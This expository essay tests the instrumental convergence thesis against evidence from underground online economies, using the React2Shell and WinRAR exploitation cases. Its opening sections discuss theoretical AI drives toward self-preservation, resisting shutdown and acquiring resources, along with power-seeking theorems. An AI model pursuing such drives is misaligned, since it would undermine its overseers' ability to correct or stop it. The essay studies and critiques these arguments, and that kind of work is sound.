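# Do actors with different goals converge on the same means? Evidence from underground online economies

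## What instrumental convergence claims, and who works in the underground economy

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that actors with widely different final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals. A final goal is something an actor wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something an actor wants because it helps with something else. For example, someone saving for a holiday and a neighbour saving for a piano have different final goals, but both need money, so both open a savings account.

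The thesis comes from the study of artificial intelligence, where writers use it to predict what a very capable machine might do even if nobody knows its goals. Its logic also applies to people. Those who steal, spy and protest through illicit online markets have different aims but work in the same surroundings, so they are a possible test case.

### The thesis as Omohundro and Bostrom stated it

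The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the instrumental convergence claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings the following year. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

The standard illustration is a robot whose only aim is to win chess games. It cannot win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that, although no programmer told it to value survival. It also has a reason to want computing power and money, because both can improve its chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorted the drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. The measures listed there include keeping copies of data in different places, acting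 through proxies, and obtaining other people's resources by trade, manipulation or theft. These would look familiar to a police investigator, though Omohundro does not make that comparison.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later remarked that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the argument. The argument is simple partly because the robot, unlike most people and organisations, has only one goal, chess, and so has no competing reason to leave the plug alone.

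The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) starts from the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It argues that several instrumental values would nonetheless raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these values, which would make an agent partly predictable even if its final goal is unknown. The paper proposes five such values and attaches conditions to each.

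| Instrumental value | Why it helps with most final goals | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still work towards its goal | The agent can copy itself, so no single copy matters much |
| Goal preservation | An agent that keeps its present goal is more likely to achieve it | Partners will deal only with an agent that changes its goals, for instance by coming to value its promises for their own sake |
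| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | The agent can rely on expert advice from others |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants | Obtaining the technology and learning to use it cost more than it brings in |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project | The agent has no cheap way to gain or use more, or its competitors are as strong as it is |

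The condition on resources matters in the underground economy because most groups there face rivals of comparable strength. Bostrom conceded that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicated the argument in ways nobody yet fully understood.

Bostrom also observed that people usually want survival as a final goal. He was not writing about crime, but his point affects what counts as evidence here. A thief's flight from the police is weak evidence, since almost anyone would want to stay out of prison whatever else they wanted. The effort people put into maintaining a server, a brand name or a criminal service is more informative, because most of them value such things for what they make possible.

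Bostrom expected observers to be able to predict the instrumental values but not the specific actions that serve them. Two groups that both hide their internet traffic would fit this expectation. If they also use the same program to hide it, that similarity needs another explanation.

These arguments are all theoretical, and critics have said so. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes much of Bostrom's list and asks for "more careful empirical work". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a means can be useful to an agent who would never adopt it. Researchers have started to run tests, but on AI models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), for example, treats convergence as holding only under certain conditions and scores language models' written answers for signs of it.

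As of early December 2026, one search of a preprint archive and one of the open web had found no study that applies the thesis to online criminals, spies or activists, though they could have missed work that uses another name for it. The closest study of the underground itself, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), uses innovation theory and evolutionary economics to examine how offenders take up AI tools. There is also a literature on the "crime-terror nexus". *Technology and the Crime-Terror Nexus* explains that the phrase covers both bargains between criminals and terrorists and cases in which one side adopts the other's methods for its own ends. Bargaining and borrowing differ from convergence in Bostrom's sense, in which each agent has its own reasons to want the means. Criminologists and security analysts wrote about these groups for other purposes,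 so any link between their findings and the thesis is an inference.

### Tools and trades

The underground economy is the online trade in illicit goods, tools and services, and the groups that use it. Hughes and colleagues describe its beginnings in the 1980s and early 1990s, when a few skilled enthusiasts met on bulletin boards, built their own tools and tried to break into corporate and government networks. Their subculture valued technical mastery and had libertarian, anti-authoritarian leanings.

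The web brought in many more people, including beginners who ran other people's tools with little idea of how they worked. Producers who sold tools to these beginners had to help them with the set-up, and in time found it more profitable to sell a finished service instead. Criminologists call this model cybercrime-as-a-service.

Six technical terms come up constantly in accounts of the trade:

- A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its owner did not intend.
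- Malware is software that someone writes to damage a device, spy on its user or take control of it.
- A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, which lets an intruder return without passing the normal checks.
- A cryptocurrency miner is a program that earns digital money by performing calculations; criminals install it on other people's machines, whose owners pay for the electricity.
- A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic until ordinary users cannot reach it.
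- Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for their release.

Much of what outsiders know about the division of labour comes from interviews. *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?* draws on seven years of research in countries including Russia, Ukraine, Romania, China, Nigeria, Brazil and the United States. Lusthaus, a sociologist, interviewed almost 250 law enforcement agents, security professionals and former cybercriminals. People still active in the business may see it differently.

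Lusthaus found that few actors are skilled in every part of the business. Learning one trade and relying on others for the rest makes more economic sense. A project leader might develop malware with a couple of programmers, then look for a salesman to market it. The buyer may then need to hire a team to deploy it. Other offenders specialise in "cashing out", or turning virtual gains into money or goods, and launderers disguise where the proceeds came from.

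Hughes and colleagues describe groups that specialise in breaking into systems and passing on the access, and others that rent out botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Customers can get servers from hosting companies that ignore complaints, and can hide where their traffic comes from by using a residential proxy, which routes it through home internet connections. Europol, the European Union's police agency, lists proxies alongside encryption and AI in the subtitle of its 2026 assessment of online crime, *The evolving threat landscape*. Buyers and sellers meet on forums, which also help strangers judge whom they can trust. Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) reports that some forums sell stolen data on the dark web.

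This division of labour makes the thesis harder to test. A spy and a thief who rent the same proxy service both want concealment, as the thesis predicts, but they conceal themselves in the same way because they use the same supplier. The market also weakens the incentive for cognitive enhancement, the third of Bostrom's values, because a group that can hire a skilled intruder has less reason to become skilled itself. Bostrom made this exception for agents with access to reliable experts.

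Hughes and colleagues argue that criminal innovators face much harsher conditions than legitimate start-ups, with no institutions to protect new ventures from predatory competitors, poor channels for information and no major source of outside capital. These pressures affect a group whatever its final goals. This makes the underground a promising place to look for similar behaviour, but it also makes that behaviour difficult to explain.

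### The actors and their apparent aims

Profit-seeking criminals are the most familiar group. They commit old offences, such as theft, fraud and extortion, to make money. Money is an odd final goal, since hardly anyone wants it except for what it buys, and Bostrom counts the pursuit of resources as a convergent means. But a comparison between groups has to stop tracing goals at some point, so it is reasonable to treat the purpose for which a group exists as its final goal and leave aside what members do with their shares.

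Money can be the end for one group and a means for another. In a report summarised by Computer Weekly, Google accuses the North Korean regime of stealing cryptocurrency to fund its missile and nuclear programmes, along with everyday running costs. A gang might steal the same coins in the same way but differ in what it does with them afterwards, which is usually the hardest part for investigators to see.

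Most state units want something other than money. Espionage units want information, and some also want quiet access to a network that they could exploit in a later crisis, which analysts call prepositioning. Influence units try to change what a foreign public believes. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for European Union institutions, counted at least 174 distinct threat actors active against those institutions and their surroundings in 2025, up from 110 the year before. In CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, espionage and prepositioning account for 38% of recorded activity and cybercrime for 30%.

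Political hackers, or hacktivists, disrupt websites and services to promote a cause. They dominate another count, by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It examined nearly 4,900 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025 and attributed almost 80% of them to hacktivists, according to MLex's *Ransomware, AI tools, hacktivism notable among EU cyber concerns, ENISA says* (2025). The two agencies looked at different targets, and a count of incidents gives the most weight to whoever attacks most often. A brief flood of traffic and a months-long intrusion may each count as one incident. Denial-of-service attacks made up 77% of ENISA's incidents, and hacktivists carried out most of those, according to ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU with AI-driven phishing*. ENISA still ranked ransomware as the threat with the greatest impact. Neither agency's percentages therefore show how many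 groups have each aim or how capable they are.

Vigilantes are a smaller and more unusual group. They break into devices without permission to secure them, or to shut down the operations of criminals who were using them. Their methods can look just like those of the people they oppose, though their stated aim is nearly the opposite.

Other groups want recognition from their peers, and may leak data or deface a website chiefly to be seen doing it. This motive is well established in the subculture. Hughes and colleagues, whose material includes more than 100 million forum and chat posts, found that newcomers value the social connections and shared identity of hacking as much as the knowledge. Members of such a group may want a famous name for its own sake, so their efforts to preserve it would be weaker evidence of convergence than the same efforts by a gang of thieves.

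Analysts often start with a threat cluster, a set of intrusions that they attribute to one actor without necessarily knowing who it is, and infer the actor's motive from its targets and conduct. This is circular when the question is whether actors with different goals behave alike. If analysts label an intruder a criminal because it installed a cryptocurrency miner, they may misclassify a spy unit that mines currency to cover its costs, and a real case of convergence disappears from the record. Conversely, a state unit that poses as a band of activists makes the actors' goals look more varied than they are.

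The word "convergence" can confuse here, because the security industry uses it for groups that collaborate, merge or share suppliers. Manky (2026), in *Cybercrime is converging. The response must converge faster*, writes that state-aligned and criminal actors may have different motives but increasingly overlap in their methods, infrastructure and supporting services. This is close to what Bostrom's thesis would predict. But Manky, an executive at the security company Fortinet, is arguing for cooperation among defenders and does not measure the overlap. Shared services could also produce much of it even if the groups do not reason alike.

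A single group can also have mixed aims. FunkSec, which emerged in late 2024, combined political messages with ransomware. ENISA, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*, treats the case as a sign of how quickly ideological branding can turn into a way to make money. If FunkSec used extortion to fund its politics, it was a political group that had adopted criminal means. If it used politics to advertise its extortion, it had the same goal as other ransomware gangs, and instrumental convergence isn't needed to explain why it acted like them.

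## Why different actors might behave alike, and how to tell the reasons apart

Two groups can behave alike without instrumental convergence. They may want the same thing or have learned their methods from the same manual. To recognise convergence in the underground economy, one needs to know how much similarity the thesis predicts among actors with different goals, and what else could produce that similarity.

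### A worked example

Suppose an intruder has broken into a company's network and can either copy the customer database and leave, or install a backdoor. The backdoor would let the intruder read the directors' email, lock the company's files for ransom, or knock its website offline. It is worth nothing in itself, but the intruder can choose the best of those three outcomes later.

We can represent intruders with all kinds of goals by giving each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1, chosen independently and with every number equally likely. Each set of four values stands for one goal. A blackmailer might rate the ransom at 0.9 and the database at 0.3, while an activist might rate the website at 0.8 and everything else close to zero.

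Leaving at once is best only if the database has the highest value of the four outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to rank highest, so this is true for a quarter of goals. The hub is the better choice for the other 75%, although none of these goals values backdoors for their own sake. With n outcomes behind the hub, the share of goals that favor it is n/(n + 1), so nine outcomes would raise it to 90%.

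Backdoors are not free, however. They take work to maintain, and every extra day on the network increases the risk of discovery. Let c be this cost, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The intruder now prefers the hub only if the best of the three outcomes beats the database by more than c. The best of three random values, m, has the probability density 3m², and the chance that the database is worth less than m − c is simply m − c. Adding up 3m²(m − c) over all values of m from c to 1 gives the share of goals that favour the hub:

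3/4 − c + c⁴/4

| Cost of the hub (c) | Share of goals for which the hub is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

The hub's advantage also depends on its three outcomes being different. If every intruder rates all three equally, the hub in effect offers one outcome. It is then the best choice for only half of goals when using it carries no penalty, and for 28% when the penalty is 0.25.

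Now suppose that every intruder wants the directors' email, rating it at 0.9 and the database at 0.2. All of them install the backdoor as long as it costs less than 0.7. An observer would see complete agreement, which is more than varied goals produce even when the hub is free. But this wouldn't be evidence about actors with different goals, because all the intruders in the sample have the same goal.

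### The theorem behind the example

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as those at the next step.

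They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the most reward, after discounting, that an agent with goal R can collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its present state whatever it does next. E is the average over a probability distribution of goals, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. By the same reasoning, the intruder's hub has a POWER of 3/4.

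These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, shutdown has the greatest POWER of all. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a meaning for "most goals" that did not favour any particular distribution, and they found one in permutations. Take any reward function, keep its list of numbers, and shuffle which state gets which number. The set of all these shuffles is the function's orbit. Action a "tends to be optimal" over action b if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour a as favour b:

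number of shuffles for which a beats b ≥ number of shuffles for which b beats a

There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the intruder's four outcomes. The database gets the highest value in 6 of them, and an outcome behind the hub gets it in the other 18. This again gives 75%, without assuming that the values are uniform random numbers.

The proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose the options behind action a contain a copy of the options behind b, meaning that after exchanging the labels of some pairs of states, everything the agent could do after b is also something it could do after a. Suppose too that the agent has no other way to reach those states. Exchanging the rewards of the paired states then turns any goal that favours b into one that favours a. No two goals turn into the same one, so the goals that favour b can never outnumber those that favour a. If a also leads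 to something worthwhile that the copy lacks, then the goals that favour a are strictly more numerous in some orbits.

Another result is that, for most reward functions, an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run does best to avoid ending up in any one inescapable state. Shutdown is usually such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score, the agent therefore does better by avoiding the ghost.

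This has limits when applied to people. An agent that judges everything by its long-run average can ignore a one-off cost, yet a cost of 0.3 was enough to make the backdoor a minority choice instead of a majority one. A group that may lose its servers next month has good reason to count such costs.

For most goals, going to a more powerful state can also be a detour. In an example from the paper's appendix, one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second route is optimal for two thirds of goals. The first route gives access to three outcomes and the second to two of those three, so only agents who want the remaining outcome need to take the first.

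Options also have to be usable to give an actor power. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can choose from an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead to two extra outcomes. An agent that learns by trying actions at random would almost certainly never find them, so a state with fewer but easier options gives it more power in practice. A beginner who buys an elaborate hacking tool may be in a similar position.

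The theorem concerns optimal behaviour in a world that the agent can fully observe. The paper notes that many real tasks are not fully observable and most learned policies are not optimal. It also gives no formal account of when power-seeking disempowers other agents, which matters here because the underground economy is full of other agents, many of them hostile.

### Which means random goals favour

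Gallow approaches the same question through decision theory and finds less convergence than Bostrom did. Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. She is no more likely to like one outcome than another, she is as likely to like an outcome as to dislike it just as strongly, and her feelings about one outcome are no guide to her feelings about the others. For any two acts in a one-off choice, she is equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear only when she has three or more acts to choose from, or when one decision leads to another.

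One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible results averages over all of them, so it tends to be middling. An act with a single sure result is more often very good or very bad, so it is more often the best available. In one example, Sia chooses among three acts that differ in this way about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. Gallow derives this bias for desires that follow a bell curve.

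Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will soon choose between a and b, and could first change her desires so that she would certainly choose a. If she already prefers a, she gains nothing from the change, and if she prefers b, she loses what she wants. Gallow expects the same reasoning to apply to many other decisions, though not all. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that drops a goal fails at anything, since it no longer has that goal.

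Finally, Sia favours choices that leave her more choices later. In a game called Take or Wait, she is offered a new prize each day, and the game ends when she accepts one. She will probably wait on the first day, because she would accept that day's prize only if she preferred it to all the later ones. The intruder's backdoor likewise keeps later choices open.

Sia won't necessarily try to stay alive, even though dying would end her choices. In Gallow's example, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette can lead to more choices than the safe option, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play.

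Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or better reasoning either. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources first. Better reasoning might be a gamble, because an agent cannot foresee what it will choose once its reasoning improves.

In both results, agents with varied goals tend to keep their options open, but the results differ on whether this protects survival. In Pac-Man, death leaves the agent with no further choices. In the roulette game, the safe choice also leaves none, while the dangerous one leads to more. How an actor should keep its options open therefore depends on its surroundings. In the underground economy, growth might give a group more options, or it might attract enough police attention to take them away. Gallow makes the related point that a larger menu of options takes longer to think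 through and can provoke resentment and competition.

### From a useful means to likely behaviour

A means can be useful to almost everyone and still have few takers. Gallow gives the example of a billion dollars, which would help with many of a person's aims but may not be worth the time and risk of trying to earn it. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

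- *Goal Realization*: certain means would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

It is hard to get from the first claim to the second because most agents want several things at once. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. People who have already chosen crime probably have weaker scruples, so we may see more Goal Pursuit in the underground than in the general population. Evidence from the underground cannot test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that some AI threat models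 depend on, because no group there has a realistic chance of gaining power on that scale.

Even Goal Realization needs some care. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis is incomplete without an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of two leading accounts supports the alarming conclusions about AI. Sharadin also notes that philosophers have long used the same kind of reasoning to reach more hopeful conclusions. On a common reading, Kant argued that people of limited abilities have reason to want a world in which others sometimes help them, whatever their goals. Convergent means can therefore include cooperation as well as theft and concealment.

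Thorstad raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The first, *premise shifting*, is that the theorem supports a different claim. If an AI system were already trying to disempower humanity, the theorem might suggest that the system would resist being switched off. But the theorem does not show that the system would want to disempower anyone. Power, in the theorem's sense, is the ability to achieve one's own goals, and an agent might seek it for a goal such as saving the whales.

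Thorstad's second objection, *threat durability*, is that designers could remove the danger too easily. They could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, and the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. If one replies that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then we can't infer much about what agents will do from the number of states, as the argument about shutdown did. The intruder example has the same weakness, since the hub's 75% fell to 50% once its three outcomes were really one.

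The third objection, *motivational inertness*, matters most for human actors. It is that facts about shuffled goals don't establish what anyone's actual goals are. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person is honest by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more shuffles that favour a crime, but doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit (the set of shuffled versions of a goal) may be more likely than others in practice.

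Real thieves and spies did not get their goals from a shuffle either, so the 75% in the example describes a space of possible goals and is not a forecast of how many groups will install backdoors. Case studies partly avoid this problem. A researcher can start with a few actors whose goals demonstrably differ and check whether they use the same means, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed.

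### Four causes of similar behaviour

When actors use the same means, there are at least four possible causes, and more than one may apply in the same case.

| Cause | Why the actors behave alike | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment structure | They face the same options, costs, rivals, suppliers and policing | Actors with different aims adopt the behaviour separately, and drop it when it stops paying |
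| Shared final aim | They want the same thing in the end | Actors with other aims, in the same surroundings, behave differently |
| Copying | They took the behaviour from a common source | They share details that serve no purpose, such as the same spelling mistake in their code |
| Selection | Groups that behaved otherwise did not last | Failed groups were more varied than the survivors |

The thesis concerns the first cause. Turner and colleagues compare it with convergent evolution in biology, in which a feature such as flight evolves independently at different times. Shared suppliers also fall under this cause, but they are a weak example of it.

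Copying does not rule out convergence altogether. A group that borrows a tool for hiding its traffic presumably had its own reason to hide.

### Copying and Galton's problem

Anthropologists encountered the problem of copying in the nineteenth century. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor called for stricter methods in the field and applied one to laws of marriage and descent. The British scientist Francis Galton heard Tylor present the work and raised an objection, published in the same journal volume. *Parasites and politics* explains that customs with a common source are copies of a single original, so they cannot count as separate results of the same cause. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

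Actors can behave alike because of inheritance or borrowing. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* notes that ignoring these links makes a sample seem to contain more independent cases than it does. The links can also produce correlations between things that have no direct effect on each other. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example of Nobel prizes and IKEA stores. Countries with more of one tend to have more of the other, largely because both are concentrated in northern Europe.

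The resulting errors can be large. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection but neighbouring nations resembled each other. A standard test should report a false relationship about 5% of the time, but it did so in up to 77% of simulations when the resemblance between neighbours was strong. The researchers also reanalysed twelve published correlations, controlling for geography and shared cultural ancestry, and found that half were compatible with no association.

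Those percentages apply only to nations, but the same kind of error could arise in studying hacking groups. Ten groups that run one leaked program are closer to one independent case than to ten. *Neighbours and relatives* observes that neighbouring cultures are often related, which makes the effects of proximity and ancestry hard to separate. Underground groups that meet on the same forum may likewise share suppliers, members and code, so it may be hard to tell how a similarity between them arose.

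### Selection without foresight

Similar behaviour can arise even among actors who neither reason nor copy. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses do not, whatever their owners were trying to do. A firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors, even if it does not maximise profit and its owners do not know what made it profitable.

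Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with good planning. If the petrol supplies then moved to another road, some stranded travellers could set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change even though no one had changed route.

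A criminal market's long survival is weak evidence of careful management unless one also knows how many such markets started, because some may last by luck alone. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss per second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Counting the markets that started is a serious problem for research on the underground, where many failed ventures probably leave little trace.

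Selection also limits what researchers can learn from interviews. Alchian imagines a survey in which every businessman denies adjusting his workforce when wages rise. They may all be telling the truth, yet the average firm may still come to use less labour, because firms that relied heavily on it are more likely to fail. Similarly, a former offender may sincerely say that nobody planned the group's cautious habits, even though those habits are why the group survived.

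In the underground, this would support Goal Realization better than Goal Pursuit. If groups with very different aims last longer when they hide their servers, then hiding servers is useful for a range of goals, but it doesn't follow that groups are likely to think of it. The comparison with firms is also imperfect, because a spy unit with a state budget doesn't need to make a profit. Its survival may depend mainly on avoiding detection.

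Alchian thought imitation mattered as well as luck. When the future is uncertain, firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and imperfect copies sometimes turn out to be improvements. Selection and copying can therefore reinforce each other, since a habit that kept one group in business by accident may become standard advice for newcomers.

### Three questions for each case

These distinctions suggest three questions to ask about any case in which underground actors behave alike.

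1. Is there independent evidence that the actors' final goals differ?
2. Did each actor adopt the behaviour independently?
3. Does the behaviour change when the environment changes?

Answering the first question requires evidence other than the behaviour being compared. Court records, leaked internal messages and the eventual use of stolen money or data are more informative than an analyst's label, which may itself be based on the group's methods. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a state unit can pose as a group of activists. If the actors turn out to have the same goal, that may explain why they behave alike, so the case cannot show convergence.

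The second question is whether the actors copied each other or a common source. Investigators can compare code, check which group acted first, and look for shared members, manuals or suppliers. Independence is a matter of degree, since almost everyone in the underground reads the same news and uses some of the same forums. Two groups that wrote different programs for the same purpose are better evidence of convergence than two that downloaded the same program.

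The third question helps to show whether actors use the same means because of their surroundings. A police raid, a price rise or a software update that closes a flaw changes the costs for many actors at once. If they use a means because its benefits outweigh its costs, fewer should use it as those costs rise. In the intruder example, raising the cost from 0 to 0.3 cuts the share of varied goals for which intruders use the hub from 75% to 45%, while the intruders who all want the directors' email keep using it until the cost reaches 0.7, when they all stop. But real groups with the same goal also differ in skill and budget, so a gradual decline does not prove that their goals differ.

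The other causes should have different effects after such a change. Copied habits may persist after the reason for them has gone, particularly if the group that copied them never knew the reason. Under selection, the overall pattern can shift without any group changing its behavior, because some groups close and others take their place. Researchers need to follow individual groups over time, because totals from before and after a police raid would look the same whether groups changed their behavior or were replaced.

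If the answer to all three questions is yes, the case supports Goal Pursuit for those actors and that means. Suppose instead that the goals differ and the behaviour responds to costs, but one group learned the behaviour from the other. The means evidently suits both goals, but the case counts as one discovery rather than two. The record often leaves one of the questions unanswered, and an unanswered question should not count as a yes.

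## One software flaw used by spies, miners and vigilantes

When a serious software flaw becomes public, actors with all kinds of goals get the chance to exploit it at about the same time. Both criminals and government-linked groups exploited two flaws that came to light in 2025. One, React2Shell, affected web servers, and the other affected WinRAR, a Windows program for compressing and opening files.

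The shared flaw is not itself evidence of convergence, because investigators looked for whoever had used it, and nobody counted the groups that heard the same news and did nothing. How each group came to use the flaw and what it did once inside are more informative.

### Two days on a Japanese server

React is a popular set of tools for building websites. React2Shell, a vulnerability in the part of React that runs on the server, let strangers run their own programs there without logging in. The flaw was made public on 3 December 2025. Microsoft warned that the default settings were vulnerable, so a site could be at risk even if its developers had made no mistake.

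JPCERT/CC coordinates the response to computer security incidents in Japan. Its *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, published in February 2026, reconstructs what happened to a single server.

| Japanese time | Event on the server |
|---|---|
| 5 December, 15:52 | Installation of a cryptocurrency miner |
| 6 December, 07:28 | Another miner installation |
| 6 December, 09:53 to 11:00 | Three installations of a backdoor called HISONIC |
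| 6 December, 15:00 | Hourly runs of an open-source tool for remote access |
| 6 December, 19:31 | Arrival of SNOWLIGHT, which downloads further malware, and a remote-control program |
| 7 December, 12:24 | Another miner installation |
| 7 December, 16:51 | New instruction to start an unidentified program every minute |
| 7 December, 19:46 | Defacement of the website with a warning |
| 7 December, 22:15 | Discovery, after a user of the site reported the warning |

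JPCERT/CC notes that other researchers have linked HISONIC to the threat cluster UNC6603 and SNOWLIGHT to UNC5174. UNC is Google's prefix for clusters it has not yet classified. In *Multiple Threat Actors Race to Exploit React2Shell Across Espionage and Criminal Operations*, Larsen lists UNC6603 among the Chinese espionage groups that Google's researchers saw using the flaw.

The warning on the website named the flaw in four languages and urged the owner to install the fix at once. JPCERT/CC found similar messages on other sites in Japan and abroad. They look like the work of a vigilante, though someone who only wanted attention could have posted them.

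The number of actors involved is unclear. The server's logs show suspicious requests from more than 100 internet addresses over the three days, but did not record their contents, so JPCERT/CC had to judge the requests by indirect signs. One attacker can also use many addresses. The scripts behind the first two miner installations had almost the same name, which suggests that the same operator may have carried out both.

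### The same mixture elsewhere

This server was probably not unusual. Ullrich (2025), in *More React2Shell Exploits CVE-2025-55182*, thought that by 15 December attackers had already broken into any server open to the simplest attacks several times. Google also saw groups linked to Iran using the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Sees 5 Chinese Groups Exploiting React2Shell for Malware Delivery*. The Russian security company BI.ZONE found in *Adversaries exploit CVE‑2025‑55182 to attack Russian companies* that intruders who attacked Russian insurance, e-commerce and IT companies mostly installed miners.

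Microsoft identified several hundred compromised machines across a range of organisations. Most of the successful break-ins it detected came from red teams, security testers whom organisations authorise to attack their own systems. Real attackers mostly installed mining software.

The red teams are a useful comparison because their purpose is unusually clear. They break in to help the owner find and fix weaknesses, which is nearly the opposite of a thief's aim, yet they used the same flaw. Microsoft does not separately describe what they did after breaking in, so the comparison covers only how they got in.

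These actors may not have found their way in independently, since few attackers write their own exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) if they can download one. SecurityWeek reports that attacks began on the day of disclosure. According to Security Affairs' *AWS*, some of the earliest attempts reached decoy servers run by Amazon and came from infrastructure that its researchers associate with two China-linked groups. Yet on 4 December the security company Rapid7 knew of no public exploit that had been shown to work, although several supposed ones were circulating (Rapid7, 2025). *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) dates the first usable public exploit to within 30 hours of the fix, which came out on the day of disclosure.

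The earliest attackers may therefore have written their own code or tried code that did not work, since a decoy server also records failed attempts. By the time the first miner reached the Japanese server, a working exploit was probably available to anyone. The break-ins there are an instance of Galton's problem, because several intruders may have used copies of one discovery.

This speed has since become normal. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, reports that 88% of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 48 hours of disclosure. These short intervals make it harder to tell from dates alone who copied whom.

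### WinRAR and the trade in exploits

Use of the WinRAR flaw spread more slowly, so it is easier to trace from group to group. The flaw let an attacker build an archive that showed the victim a harmless document while installing malware in the background.

On 7 July 2025 a seller using the name "zeroplayer" advertised an exploit for an unknown WinRAR flaw on a Russian-language forum for $80,000. Obrela's *WinRAR 0-Day Remote Code Execution (RCE) Exploit for Sale* (2025) recorded the advert ten days later, before any such flaw was public. On 18 July researchers at the security company ESET found RomCom, a Russia-aligned group, exploiting an undisclosed WinRAR flaw. On 22 July another group, Paper Werewolf, used what appears to be the same flaw against Russian targets, according to BI.ZONE's *Paper Werewolf targets Russia with WinRAR zero‑day vulnerability*. WinRAR's developer released a fix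 on 30 July.

RomCom and Paper Werewolf seem to work for opposing sides. RomCom's emails went to companies in Europe and Canada, while Paper Werewolf posed as a Russian research institute and sent victims a letter that seemed to come from a government ministry. A common supplier seems more likely than both groups discovering the same flaw in the same month by chance. BI.ZONE suggests that Paper Werewolf may have bought the advertised exploit. ESET says RomCom could have bought its exploit or developed it, but neither company documents a purchase.

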